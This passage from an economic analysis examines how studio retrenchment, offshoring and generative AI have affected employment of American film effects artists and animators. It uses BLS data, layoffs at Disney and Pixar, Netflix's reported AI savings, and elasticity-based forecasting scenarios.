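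The imbalance between buyers and sellers is a better explanation. Six studios awarded most of the work, and more than 500 companies competed for it. One of the society's interviewees pointed out that if a few large houses had merged to gain bargaining power, a studio could have set up a new competitor with a single $30 million contract. Cheap software and a steady supply of graduates made that threat believable. When Ross asked deFaria why effects houses got no share of a film's profits, deFaria replied that such shares were "not a reward" and depended on what each side could negotiate.

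Fixed bids made thin profits dangerous because the effects house had to pay for the director's changes. The lack of a union mattered less as a cause of this financial pressure than for how it affected the artists. By 2013 labour was the largest cost at an effects house, so a manager short of money had little else to cut. A union could have made it harder to cut overtime pay and health cover, but it could not have brought Rhythm & Hues another film.

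In the Animation Guild (2013) newsletter, Hulett compared effects workers with the television animators of the 1970s. Most of the drawing had moved abroad and stayed there, yet by 2013 more people worked in animation in Southern California than when all of it was done locally. He expected wire removal, crowd scenes and compositing to move abroad too, while planning and the most spectacular shots stayed. He did not expect the job security and rising wages of the 1990s to return.

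## Falling production and the arrival of generative AI, 2020 to 2026

Production companies in the American film and video industry employed 185,200 people in February 2026, 49,000 (21 per cent) fewer than ten years earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026). In the last few years of that period, studios began to use generative AI, software trained on existing pictures, video, sound or text that can produce new material on request. Most of the jobs, however, had gone before AI could do much of the work.

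The February figure is preliminary and 15,000 below January's, so it could mislead on its own. However, comparing the averages of the first and last twelve months in the series gives the same 21 per cent.

The ten-year comparison also does not show a boom in between. Employment stayed at around 240,000 until the pandemic, when production companies cut 109,000 jobs in three months. The companies had restored all of those jobs by May 2021 and kept hiring until October 2022, when they employed 289,100 people. By February 2026, employment had fallen from that peak by 103,900 jobs, or 36 per cent.

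| Period | Change in jobs | Events |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 to April 2023 | −37,300 | streaming companies cut costs |
| April to October 2023 | −47,700 | writers' and actors' strikes |
| October 2023 to February 2024 | +28,700 | filming resumed |
| February to November 2024 | −36,000 | studios ordered less |
| November 2024 to February 2026 | −11,600 | AI use spread |

The bureau says that strikes contributed to the downward trend. Film and television writers were on strike from May to September 2023 and actors from July to November, which fits the second row of the table. But companies had cut 37,300 jobs before either strike began. They restored only 60 per cent of the jobs lost during the strikes, and then cut another 36,000 when the writers and actors were back at work. (The first row includes a drop of 35,700 in a single month, January 2023. Part of that may come from the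 way the bureau compiles the series.)

These figures cover camera crews, set builders and office staff as well as artists, and the bureau puts many effects and post-production companies in a different category. A broader index, FRED's *Employment for Information*, includes those companies, cinemas and the self-employed. It fell by 16 per cent between 2022 and 2025, while the number of employees at production companies and cinemas combined fell by 21 per cent. Self-employment therefore probably held up better than staff jobs, and some people who lost staff jobs may have gone freelance.

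### Effects artists on company payrolls

The bureau's annual survey of employers shows a steeper fall for effects artists and animators. The figures below come from WageDex's *Special Effects Artists and Animators Salary*, a page that republishes the survey.

| May | Employees |
| --- | --- |
| 2019 | 29,340 |
| 2020 | 26,460 |
| 2021 | 20,430 |
| 2022 | 35,990 |
| 2023 | 29,940 |
| 2024 | 21,280 |
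| 2025 | 19,970 |

The number of employees fell by a third from 2023 to 2025. WageDex's copy of the Bureau of Labor Statistics data matches the bureau's own pages for *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2021* and *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2022*. Its 2025 figure is also consistent with the bureau's career profile *Special Effects Artists and Animators*, updated in October 2026, which lists 51,900 jobs in 2025. Self-employed workers held 63 per cent of those jobs, which leaves about 19,200 employees.

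A change in survey method does not explain the fall. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics* lists only one change after 2022, a new set of metropolitan boundaries, which should not affect a national total. The government shutdown of autumn 2025 delayed the latest survey, but the bureau kept its methods the same, according to its *Occupational Employment and Wages Technical Note*.

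The high starting point is harder to trust. The estimate rose by 76 per cent between 2021 and 2022, although each year's figure pools three years of survey answers and should change slowly. The bureau had introduced a new statistical model in 2021 and new industry codes in 2022. The model uses answers from about ten similar employers to estimate the staff of each employer that did not respond or was not surveyed. In a small occupation, a few unusual answers could change the total substantially. The 2025 figure is only 2 per cent below the 2021 figure.

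The 2021 and 2022 estimates both had standard errors of nearly 10 per cent. If the later estimates are about as uncertain, the true fall from 2023 to 2025 could plausibly be between 3,000 and 17,000 jobs, though this range is rough because the 2023 and 2025 estimates share some survey answers. Employment very probably fell, but the figure of a third is too imprecise to rely on.

Employment of these artists fell by roughly a third both at film and video companies and at software publishers, which include games companies. By the percentages in the career profile, film and video companies employed about 5,200 of them in 2025, compared with 8,220 in May 2020. Software publishers employed about 3,600, compared with 5,300. A cause found only in Hollywood therefore can't explain the whole decline.

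The remaining artists' median wage rose from $98,950 in 2022 to $102,030 in 2025, but after inflation it fell by about 6 per cent.

### A larger union

The Animation Guild's apparent growth may partly reflect union organising rather than new jobs. The guild had about 6,000 members at the end of 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hollywood’s animation workers are unionizing at a rapid pace. Here’s why*. Nearly 1,000 people had won the right to join since December 2021, and at least 668 of them were production workers, such as coordinators and managers, who plan the work and pass material between artists. The guild had not represented any production workers before then. It had also begun to organise people outside Los Angeles County.

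In December 2015, 3,418 people were working under guild contracts. If they made up 87 per cent of the membership, as in 2010, the guild had about 3,900 members then and gained about 2,100 over the next eight years. Newly organised staff could account for nearly half of that gain. They already had jobs, and some joined because they were afraid of losing them. Em Hagen, a coordinator at Cartoon Network, told the newspaper that they and their peers had begun to worry about their futures after Warner Bros. merged with Discovery in 2022 and laid off many staff.

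### Fewer commissions

Streaming services had spent heavily to attract subscribers, and from 2022 investors wanted profits instead. The American channel FX, which counted scripted television series every year, found about 600 in 2022 and 516 in 2023. The number of titles is a term in the employment identity, so this 14 per cent fall reduces work for everyone from carpenters to compositors.

In 2023 Disney's chief executive, Bob Iger, set a target of $7.5 billion in savings. In May 2024 Pixar cut about 175 jobs, 14 per cent of its staff, as it stopped making series for Disney's streaming service and focused again on feature films.

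Effects houses felt the shortage of orders soon afterwards. The French company Technicolor Group owned the effects house MPC, the advertising effects company The Mill and the animation studio Mikros. It ran out of money in February 2025, and most of its roughly 440 British employees lost their jobs within days. Its chief executive, Caroline Parot, told staff that the causes were the slow recovery from the pandemic, an expensive separation from its former parent company, and the writers' strike, which had led customers to delay orders. She did not list AI among the causes. Like Rhythm & Hues in 2013, Technicolor had kept paying artists while it waited for films.

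Most of Technicolor's artists worked outside the United States, in cities such as London, Montreal and Bangalore, so their jobs never appeared in the American figures. A film that was never made also looks the same in those figures as one made in a country with better subsidies.

### The Disney and Pixar cuts of 2026

Disney announced job cuts repeatedly in 2026, the year Josh D'Amaro took over as chief executive. Lang (2026) lists them in *Disney’s Year Of Cuts Continues, Thousands More Layoffs Incoming*, published on the trade site Cartoon Brew. Disney merged its marketing departments in January, eliminated about 1,000 jobs in April and hundreds more in July, and made further cuts in September. In November, Bloomberg reported that Disney would cut thousands more jobs and had asked some managers to reduce their annual costs by 20 per cent. That target covers all expenses, so it doesn't mean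 a fifth of the staff will leave.

Pixar was among the divisions hit hardest in July, but reports differ on how many jobs it lost. *Pixar hit hardest as Disney layoffs eliminate 108 jobs at animation studio* (Chowdhury, 2026) put the figure at 108. *Pixar Announces Large Round of Layoffs* (Maxwell, 2026) gave about 116, which Disney had not confirmed, and by November Lang put it at roughly 150. If Pixar's staff had stayed near its level after the 2024 layoffs, the studio cut between 10 and 14 per cent of its jobs.

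Taylor (2026), in *Disney Lays Off Hundreds of Staffers, Pixar Hit Hard*, pointed out that *Toy Story 5* was approaching $1 billion worldwide when the layoffs began, so poor ticket sales can't have been the reason this time. Disney's revenue had risen by 7 per cent in the latest quarter and its operating income by 21 per cent. Lang (2026), in *Pixar Hit By Disney Layoffs Amid ‘Long And Lean’ Production Shift*, connects the cuts with a change in how Pixar makes films. If "long and lean" means smaller crews working for longer, the hours spent on a film may fall much less than the number of people working on it.

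Some news reports said that adopting AI had motivated Disney's November plans. Two film scholars disputed this in Newsweek's *What Disney layoffs tell us about the future of jobs* (Cameron, 2026). Kate Fortmueller of Georgia State University saw the layoffs as part of a wider contraction, with studios and streaming companies producing less after the "Peak TV" years of 2013 to 2022. Miranda Banks of Loyola Marymount University thought the reasons were specific to Disney. Either explanation could account for the layoffs without AI, though neither rules it out.

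Most of what is known about Disney's AI plans dates from after the Pixar cuts. Its new chief technology officer, Karandeep Anand, arrived in September with instructions to standardise the AI systems used across its businesses. Cheng (2026) reported in *Josh D’Amaro Is Dragging Disney Into the AI Era, Kicking and Screaming* that longtime executives with their own carefully developed production systems were resisting. In November Disney announced a partnership with the software company Adobe. Lang (2026) reported in *Disney, Adobe Partner On AI Tools To Automate Concept Art* that the partnership's tools would automate some concept art, the pictures artists make before production to settle how a film will look. Those tools might replace concept artists later, but they can't have replaced anyone at Pixar in July.

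AI can also lead to layoffs even when it can't do the work of the people laid off, because a company may cut staff to pay for it. Disney was hiring AI specialists and buying new technology while it laid off other staff, and D'Amaro reportedly planned to spend part of the savings on technology.

### What the tools do in a production line

Rotoscoping is the simplest case. The artist clicks on an actor in one frame instead of outlining the actor in every frame, and the software predicts which pixels belong to the actor and follows them through the shot. The artist then corrects the frames where the software has missed a hand or included part of a chair. The result is an ordinary matte, so the compositor's job stays the same. To remove a wire or a logo, the artist marks the area, and the software fills it in using other frames that show what was behind the object.

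These tasks had been moving to India and other low-wage countries since the 2000s, so many of the first artists to lose work to this software may be in Mumbai or Chennai, which the American surveys don't cover.

In hand-drawn animation, AI can turn a rough sketch into finished line art or draw the frames between two key poses. Marc Levoy's 1976 in-betweening program could move strokes only in straight lines, but software trained on finished animation can estimate how an arm swings or which part of a face comes into view as a head turns.

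Image generators can supply backgrounds. Citing a shortage of animators, Netflix used one for *The Dog & the Boy*, a three-minute Japanese cartoon released in January 2023. A person reworked the images by hand, and the credits listed the background designer as "AI (+Human)".

Video generators make whole shots. During training, the software adds random noise to real footage and learns to remove it. To make a new shot, it starts with pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by a written description, a still picture or some rough footage. Nobody has to build a three-dimensional model, rig a character or place the lights, so one tool can bypass several departments.

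Generative AI can also bypass the controls those departments provide. A Pixar animator could slow Woody's arm by moving a key frame, without changing anything else in the shot. If an artist asks a video generator for a slower arm, the sleeve may change too. Generated footage usually comes as a flat picture without an alpha channel, so if only part of it belongs in the final shot, someone has to cut that part out. These limits will matter more to directors who expect to revise an effects film until the last minute than to those who need one shot of a distant city.

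### The savings that Netflix reports

The best-known early example is *El Eternauta*, an Argentine science-fiction series that Netflix released in April 2025. Its makers worked with a Netflix effects group to create a scene of a building collapsing in Buenos Aires using generative AI. In July 2025 Ted Sarandos, Netflix's co-chief executive, told investors that they had finished the scene ten times faster than they could have with conventional effects, and that it was the first AI-generated final footage in a Netflix series or film.

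He did not say how many hours or people the scene took, but he said conventional effects would have cost too much for a series with that budget. If so, no effects artist lost work on the scene, because the makers would otherwise have left it out or written something smaller. Chuck Jones's estimate that photocopying halved the cost of *One Hundred and One Dalmatians* had the same weakness, since he was comparing the film with a version nobody would have paid for.

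A year later Netflix was using generative AI far more widely. In July 2026 it reported that about 300 of its titles had used the technology so far that year, mostly in post-production (Lang, 2026, *Netflix Says GenAI Was Used On Around 300 Titles In 2026*). The uses included crowds, battles and environments (Vivek, 2026, *Netflix says it has used AI in over 300 titles*). A title counts whether it contains one generated shot or several hundred, so the total gives little indication of how much work the tools replaced.

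AlloCiné's *Deux fois plus vite, à moitié prix* (2026), an article about the same quarterly report, has a headline that quotes a saving of half the time and half the cost. This is much smaller than the saving on *El Eternauta*, but the two claims are compatible. Suppose AI makes some steps of a shot ten times cheaper, and people do the rest as before. If those steps used to account for 56 per cent of the cost, the whole shot becomes half as expensive:

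new cost = 1 − 0.9 × 0.56 ≈ 0.5

Filming, supervision, compositing and corrections could easily make up the other 44 per cent.

Both savings are Netflix's own figures, which it gave to investors who wanted to hear that it was controlling its costs. It did not include the number of people who worked on the shots. Halving the cost might lead Netflix to hire fewer artists, or its directors might use the savings to make twice as many battles, as Disney's directors did with the savings from CAPS. Netflix has so far published nothing that shows which is happening.

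### Which came first

When production employment peaked in October 2022, no tool could generate video good enough for a studio to use in a film. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November, so film jobs seem to collapse on a graph just as generative AI arrives, but ChatGPT produced text.

Some productions used AI tools early. Evan Halleck, an effects artist on *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2022), used software from the company Runway to speed up rotoscoping in a scene where the leading characters are rocks. Marvel's series *Secret Invasion* premiered in June 2023 with AI-generated opening titles. OpenAI showed its video generator Sora in February 2024 and released it to the public that December.

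Production companies cut 92,300 jobs between the 2022 peak and November 2024, five months before *El Eternauta* was released. Those cuts made up 89 per cent of the total decline to February 2026. From April 2025 to February 2026, while AI use was spreading, the companies cut another 9,000 jobs, reducing employment by about 5 per cent.

The figures for effects artists follow the same pattern. Of the 9,970 jobs lost between May 2023 and May 2025, 8,660 went in the first year. The survey's method also makes it more likely that these losses came from employers shrinking or closing. The bureau updates each employer's total headcount every year, but the mix of occupations comes from survey responses that can be two and a half years old. The estimate therefore drops soon after an effects house closes, but it may take years to show that one has replaced ten rotoscope artists with ten programmers.

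The dates don't completely rule out AI as a cause. Managers who expected to need fewer artists could have stopped hiring before the software was ready, much as Disney dismantled its clean-up department because executives believed that hand-drawn films had no future. These series also don't cover most of 2026. The survey of effects artists ends in May 2025, 14 months before Netflix reported using AI on 300 titles, so it can't show whether AI has had a large effect since then.

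### Two forecasts from 2023 and 2024

At a Bloomberg conference in Singapore in November 2023, DreamWorks co-founder Jeffrey Katzenberg said that a first-rate animated film used to take 500 artists five years, and that in three years it would not take 10 per cent of that. He may have meant fewer than 50 artists or less than a tenth of the total labour. Fifty was also the low end of the crew size that his company's head of artistic development had thought possible in about 2004.

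The three years ended in November 2026, and no employment figure shows anything close to a 90 per cent fall. Pixar, which makes the kind of film he was describing, cut roughly a tenth of its staff in 2026. These figures are a poor test of his prediction, though, because it was about what a film would need, and studios may take much longer to change how they work. A feature that reached cinemas in 2026 probably entered production before the best tools existed. The first fair comparison will be the crew of a large feature that a studio starts now.

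The second forecast came from CVL Economics, a consultancy that surveyed 300 entertainment executives and managers at the end of 2023. Three-quarters of them said that generative AI had already helped to eliminate, reduce or consolidate jobs in their part of the business. About a third expected it to affect 3D modellers within three years, about a quarter compositors, and only around 15 per cent storyboard artists, illustrators and animators. CVL estimated from the answers that AI would disrupt nearly 204,000 American entertainment jobs by 2026, including 118,500 in film, television and animation.

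The claim that AI has eliminated 200,000 creative jobs probably comes from this study. But CVL's figure is a forecast, not a count of people who had lost jobs. It includes music and games, and "disrupted" jobs can include those that employers merge or change. The Animation Guild and other artists' organisations commissioned the study while they were seeking protection from AI.

The executives' answers about the past are also hard to reconcile with the tools they had. At the end of 2023, AI could help with concept art, scripts and simple rotoscoping, but with hardly any finished footage. Some respondents may have been describing layoffs they would have made without AI. Their expectations still matter because these executives decide how many artists to hire.

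Production companies cut 19 per cent of their jobs between December 2023 and February 2026. Most of those cuts came in 2024, when studios were producing less, so they are not evidence that CVL was right to predict that AI would affect 21 per cent of film, television and animation jobs, even though the two figures are close.

### What union contracts require

The Animation Guild's current contract, which runs until July 2027, requires studios to tell employees when a job involves generative AI and lets them ask to discuss it. Studios can still require artists to use the software. The contract sets no minimum crew size and does not stop a studio from making a job unnecessary. Some members of the guild's own negotiating committee opposed the deal in late 2024 because they thought these terms were too weak, but about three-quarters of the members who voted approved it.

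The guild once had a stronger protection, the runaway clause on overseas work, which it won in 1979 and lost in 1982. A similar clause for AI would require a studio to employ its artists before generating any footage. But the guild bargained in 2024 while many of its members were out of work.

Most effects artists have no such contract. Effects workers employed directly by Walt Disney Pictures voted to join IATSE in 2023, the Los Angeles Times reported, but the independent effects houses are still largely non-union. The 63 per cent of artists who are self-employed have no right to bargain collectively under American labour law.

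### Studio heads and new artists

In October 2026, seven executives, including the heads of ILM, Sony Pictures Imageworks and Skydance Animation, discussed AI and jobs at the View Conference in Turin. *Animation And VFX Leaders Discuss AI And Jobs At View Conference* (Lang, 2026) reports that they generally described AI as part of a wider change in technology and did not expect it to replace established methods immediately. Shawn Walsh of the effects company Cinesite warned against dropping a whole process for one "that has an unknown end". He thought studios would need effects artists for the foreseeable future "to manage this transition to whatever we're transitioning to".

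Walsh's company sells artists' work, so he has a commercial interest in saying that studios will need it. He also did not say how many artists they would need once the transition ends. Laurens Ehrmann, founder of the French effects house The Yard, stressed that artists must develop their judgement as the tools speed up production. That is harder if the simple jobs disappear, because many compositors learned to judge an image by spending their first years outlining actors and painting out wires.

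There is little direct evidence on whether studios have stopped hiring beginners, but pay offers an indirect test. If companies had cut mainly junior jobs, the lowest-paid remaining artists would be earning more relative to the typical artist. In 2021 the bottom tenth of employed effects artists and animators earned less than 58 per cent of the median wage, and in 2025 less than 57 per cent. So up to May 2025 there is no sign that junior jobs were disappearing faster than others. The test is imperfect, however, because the bureau changed how it processes wages in 2022 and some low-paid artists are experienced people in cheap cities.

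The bureau has lowered its forecast for effects artists and animators, including the self-employed. It had projected that their number would grow by 1.6 per cent between 2024 and 2034, with about 5,000 openings a year. In October 2026 it projected no growth between 2025 and 2035 and about 4,200 openings a year, most of them to replace people who retire or change occupation. It expects games, films and television to keep demand up, but adds that AI can speed up some tasks and "may dampen demand for this occupation". Beginners will also compete for these openings with experienced artists who have lost their jobs since 2022.

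## Using the record to forecast generative AI's effect on film jobs

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects demand for effects artists and animators to offset whatever work AI takes from them over the next decade. The bureau's past forecasts give some idea of how far to trust this one, and the effects of earlier tools on film jobs hint at what to expect from AI.

### Five earlier tools compared

"Industry" in this table often means one employer or one union, because those are the counts that exist.

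| | Photocopier, 1959–61 | Hanna-Barbera's computer, 1980s | CAPS, from 1989 | Digital effects, 1990s to 2019 | Computer animation, from 1995 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task automated | tracing onto cels | colouring and filming cels | copying, painting and filming cels | optical printing, some model work | in-betweening, clean-up, colouring |
| Saving promised | no figure | no figure | no figure | no figure | features with 50 or 60 people |
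| Saving achieved | film 33–40% cheaper, partly for other reasons | colouring ten times faster | none per film | no figure | about 100 people a film at DreamWorks |
| Headcount in the craft | inkers: perhaps 40 to 2 | no figure | no figure | no figure | Disney clean-up: over 90 to 6 (planned) |
| Headcount in the industry | Disney animation: 551 to 75 | Animation Guild: over 2,000 to 800 | Disney animation: 125 to 1,500 | US artists and animators: 31,120 to 26,460 | Disney animation: 2,200 to 600 |
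| Wages | no figure | no figure | animators' pay nearly doubled | up 31% after inflation | hand-drawn animators: down 45% after inflation |
| Output | Disney features: 5 in the 1950s, 3 in the 1960s | no figure | Disney features a year: doubled | shots in a *Star Wars* film: 365 to 1,980 | no figure |
| Location | stayed at Disney | mostly Asia | Los Angeles, Florida, Paris | Canada, Britain, New Zealand, India | Disney closed Florida, Paris and Tokyo |

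Twelve of the 40 cells are empty. Producers expected all five tools to save labour, but only the 2004 prediction of much smaller crews included a number.

The two crafts with recorded headcounts each lost more than 90 per cent of their workers. The usual loss was probably smaller, because people are more likely to remember and count a trade that vanished. Rotoscope artists, for example, kept much of their work when they moved to computers, and there is no count of them.

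Industry headcounts rose and fell, usually for reasons that had little to do with the tool. Disney made fewer films after *Sleeping Beauty* lost money and more after *The Little Mermaid* was profitable. Hanna-Barbera's computer worked very well, but the drawing work still moved to Asia. With only five overlapping cases and so many other causes, the table can't show a new tool's average effect on employment.

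For digital effects, the table compares only 2000 with 2020. The bureau's survey of employers covers some of the years between, in *Occupational Employment and Wages, November 2003* and the editions for May 2005, May 2008 and May 2011.

| Date | Employees | Mean pay in 2020 dollars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | 31,120 | $67,100 |
| November 2003 | 32,030 | $75,300 |
| May 2005 | 23,790 | $75,900 |
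| May 2008 | 31,500 | $75,000 |
| May 2011 | 28,400 | $78,300 |
| May 2020 | 26,460 | $88,100 |

The count fell by 26 per cent between 2003 and 2005 and had recovered by 2008. Disney's layoffs in those years numbered in the hundreds, far too few to explain a drop of 8,000, so survey error probably accounts for a good part of it. The count fell by more between 2023 and 2025, by a third, but the earlier fall was similar and happened without generative AI.

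### The bureau's ten-year forecasts

The Bureau of Labor Statistics also publishes a broader count that includes the self-employed, and forecasts it ten years ahead. Its *Multimedia Artists and Animators* gives the forecast from 2010, and *So you want to be in pictures*, by bureau economist Zilberman (2018), gives the one from 2016. The 2020 figures come from Gladeo's careers page *Character Animator*.

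| From | Jobs then | Forecast | Latest count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | 66,500 | 72,000 in 2020 (+8%) | 62,400 in 2020 (−6%) |
| 2016 | 73,700 | 79,900 in 2026 (+8%) | 51,900 in 2025 (−30%) |
| 2020 | 62,400 | 72,300 in 2030 (+16%) | 51,900 in 2025 (−17%) |
| 2024 | 57,100 | 58,000 in 2034 (+2%) | 51,900 in 2025 (−9%) |
| 2025 | 51,900 | 51,800 in 2035 (0%) | too early |

Only the first forecast has run its full ten years, and it got the direction wrong. The second would need a 54 per cent rise in a single year to come true. A forecast of no change would have been closer both times, though still too high.

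In 2012 the bureau expected jobs for these artists in film and video to fall by 5 per cent over the decade, because studios were sending animation abroad. They rose by roughly 12 per cent instead, from about 7,300 in 2010 (11 per cent of the artists' total) to 8,220 in May 2020. The bureau was about right on software publishers, where it expected a 49 per cent rise and jobs went from about 3,300 to 5,300. Most of the overall decline seems to have been among the self-employed, who are the hardest to count.

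Zilberman expected growth because television was booming. American channels and streaming services made 455 scripted series in 2016, 71 per cent more than five years earlier, and he saw no sign of a peak. The count did not peak for another six years, when it reached about 600. Yet there were fewer artists in 2020 than in 2016, so he was wrong about jobs despite being right about demand. His article did not discuss foreign competition, which the bureau had said in 2012 would slow growth.

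The Bureau of Labor Statistics' forecasts are better than this for most occupations, but not by a wide margin. Its *Occupational Projections Evaluation* reports that the bureau correctly predicted growth or decline for 78 per cent of occupations, both from 2006 to 2016 and from 2008 to 2018. This is an easy test because most occupations grow. When the bureau predicted which occupations would grow faster than the economy as a whole, it was right 57 per cent of the time in the first period and 52 per cent in the second, hardly better than tossing a coin. Average growth also fell short of the forecast in both periods, which the bureau attributes to the recession of 2007 to 2009 and the slow recovery.

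The Bureau of Labor Statistics' recent job growth forecasts for artists and animators have fallen, following declines in the job market. It forecast growth of 16 per cent from 2020, 8 per cent from 2022 (as reported by the careers site Career Girls), 4 per cent from 2023, 2 per cent from 2024 and zero from 2025. Over the last four forecasts, the number of openings it expected each year fell from 9,400 to 4,200.

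The reasons behind the forecasts have changed much less. In August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected demand to come from more realistic games, more elaborate effects, three-dimensional films and graphics for phones, almost exactly as it had in 2012. But it now expected AI, instead of animators overseas, to limit growth. The bureau doesn't estimate how many jobs AI will eliminate, so its forecast of 51,800 jobs could reflect a small loss and weak demand or a large loss and strong demand.

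### A 1.5 per cent risk of automation

In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) tried to estimate which jobs computers could take over. They labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, then trained a statistical model to estimate the probability of automation for the rest of their 702 occupations. The model used measures of what each job requires, including originality and knowledge of the fine arts, which they expected to be difficult to automate.

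Multimedia artists and animators got a probability of 1.5 per cent, the 68th lowest and about the same as chief executives. Film editors got 31 per cent, actors 37 per cent, camera operators 60 per cent and costume attendants 61 per cent.

Falling employment can't prove the estimate wrong, because Frey and Osborne asked what computers could do, and most of the recent job losses had other causes. But their ranking looks poor, because software can now generate whole shots, while a person still has to dress the actors. The need for originality has given little protection to a job that also involves a lot of outlining, painting out and redrawing.

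People in the film business have tended to make the opposite mistake. The 2004 prediction of small crews and the 2023 forecasts from Katzenberg and CVL all described larger effects than employment figures can confirm.

### A tool that removes part of the work

A forecast can start with a tool and work out how many more shots studios would have to order to keep everyone employed, rather than extrapolate from old forecasts. Suppose a tool cuts 80 per cent of the hours spent on tasks that make up 30 per cent of the labour in a shot. The figures are invented, but rotoscoping, wire removal and simple clean-up might be such tasks.

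hours per shot = 1 − (0.8 × 0.3) = 0.76

Each shot takes 24 per cent fewer hours, so the number of shots must rise by 32 per cent to keep total hours level (1 ÷ 0.76 = 1.32).

Whether it rises that much depends on the elasticity of demand, ε. Under the rule derived from Bessen's work, employment becomes 0.76^(1 − ε) times its original level. The next table starts with 100 workers, 30 of them on the tasks that the tool speeds up.

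| Elasticity | Shots (was 100) | Workers on automated tasks (was 30) | Other workers (was 70) | All workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 115 | 7 | 80 | 87 |
| 1 | 132 | 8 | 92 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 151 | 9 | 106 | 115 |

At every elasticity in the table, the automated tasks lose at least two-thirds of their workers and the other tasks gain workers. With an elasticity of 1, total employment doesn't change, but 22 people lose their jobs or have to learn a different one.

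American film and video companies employed about 5,200 effects artists and animators in 2025. A fall to 87 per cent of that number would leave about 4,500, and a rise to 115 per cent would bring it to about 6,000. Either change would be smaller than the swings of the past few years, so it might not show up in the employment survey.

### A tool that removes nearly all of it

If the tool cuts 90 per cent of all the labour in a shot, output must rise tenfold to keep everyone employed. At an elasticity of 0.5, employment falls to 32 per cent of its old level. At 1 it stays the same, and at 1.5 it rises to 316 per cent.

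The rule stops being believable at the last result, which requires studios to order 32 times as many shots or make 32 effects films for every one they make today. Bessen found that elasticity falls as a market becomes saturated, and a tenfold drop in cost would saturate this one quickly.

A rough way to allow for that is to change the elasticity partway, for example from 1.5 to 0.5 once the cost of a shot has halved.

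first half of the fall in cost: employment = 0.5^(−0.5) = 1.41

rest of the fall, from 0.5 to 0.1: employment = 1.41 × 0.2^(0.5) = 0.63

So as the same tool improves, it would first raise employment by 41 per cent and later leave it 37 per cent below where it started. If artists' employment rose for a few years after AI arrived, that would not show that their jobs were safe.

### Relaxing the assumptions

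Optimists are counting on the case in which a partial tool creates jobs, so the rows below test it. Each row changes one assumption and keeps the elasticity at 1.5.

| Change | Workers (was 100) |
| --- | --- |
| none | 115 |
| half the saving becomes profit | 92 |
| all of it becomes profit | 76 |
| a quarter of the work moves abroad | 86 |
| checking AI output adds 10 hours per 100 | 108 |
| 10 hours per 100 of new work that buyers want | 130 |
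| studios have not yet ordered more shots | 76 |

Competition will probably prevent effects houses from keeping the savings from generative AI as profit, but a studio that uses the tool itself can keep them, and investors want higher profits. Like profit, fees for software and computing stop the price of a shot from falling as far as the hours of work it requires.

Generative AI could shift film jobs either toward or away from high-wage places. Low wages matter less when a shot needs fewer hours of work, which is how the Canadian company Funbag brought animation back to Ottawa. But wage subsidies reduce what a studio saves by automating. At British Columbia's 2012 rates, an artist paid $50 an hour cost the studio only $24.75 after the tax credit, so a tool that replaced an hour of that artist's work saved about half as much as it would have in Los Angeles. If governments keep subsidising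 wages but not software, studios would have more reason to automate in California than in Vancouver.

The rows on new work draw on *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which divides the effect of technology on labour into three parts. Machines take over tasks that people did, lower costs raise demand for the tasks people still do, and new tasks appear that people do better than machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that new tasks roughly made up for automation in the American economy in the four decades after 1947, but not in the three decades after 1987.

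New tasks have appeared in film before, such as previsualisation, which gave directors something they were willing to pay for. But extra work does not always raise employment. Correcting a badly generated sleeve makes a shot more expensive without adding anything the director wanted. When demand is elastic, studios then order fewer shots, and total employment ends up lower than if no corrections had been needed.

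The delay before additional films create work may matter most to the people now in these jobs. Studios can cut hours as soon as a tool works, but extra films take years to write, finance and shoot. Employment could drop to 76 before it rises to 115, and an artist who leaves the business in the meantime may not come back.

Slow adoption would soften the drop. If hours per shot fell by 24 per cent over ten years and studios ordered no more shots, employment would shrink by 2.7 per cent a year. The bureau expects people leaving the occupation to create openings equal to about 8 per cent of jobs each year, so companies could make the whole cut by leaving a third of those openings unfilled. Nobody would need to lose a job, but beginners would be hurt most. Over two years, the same cut would be 13 per cent a year, and layoffs would be unavoidable.

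### One step or most of them

All these calculations treat AI as a larger version of the earlier tools, and it may not be. The inkers whom the photocopier displaced could still paint cels, and DreamWorks' background painters could later move into lighting. A video generator does the work of several departments at once, so the people it displaces have fewer related jobs to move to. It also keeps improving, whereas the photocopier copied lines in 1961 and still did only that ten years later. A year or more of retraining was worthwhile for DreamWorks' artists when the software would last a decade, but it is much less so if next year's model makes the new skill unnecessary.

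Studies of freelancers suggest that employers can respond quickly. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found in *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025) that postings for image-creation work on a large online job site fell by 17 per cent after image generators appeared, relative to postings for work that depends on manual skills. These were mostly small jobs, and a client who needs one picture can switch to AI without reorganising a production process. But most American effects artists and animators are self-employed, and some do this kind of work between films.

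If AI capabilities advance as some forecasters now expect, near-total automation could arrive soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. They also expect AI to outdo the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their main evidence is an estimate that progress at one leading company was already 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Their forecasts have also been wrong, but by underestimating progress. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speedup that large by November 2026.

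If AI could do every part of an effects artist's job, the elasticity rule would no longer apply.

By contrast, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will keep improving quickly but argue that people and organisations will adapt more slowly, and that the speed of adaptation will determine how quickly AI has effects. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents.

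Effects work contains both kinds of task. A supervisor can check a matte against the footage in seconds, while the director decides whether a monster is frightening enough and may feel differently after the next edit. If Kapoor and colleagues are right about the gap, AI will keep taking over outlining and clean-up much faster than it takes over work that depends on a director's judgment.

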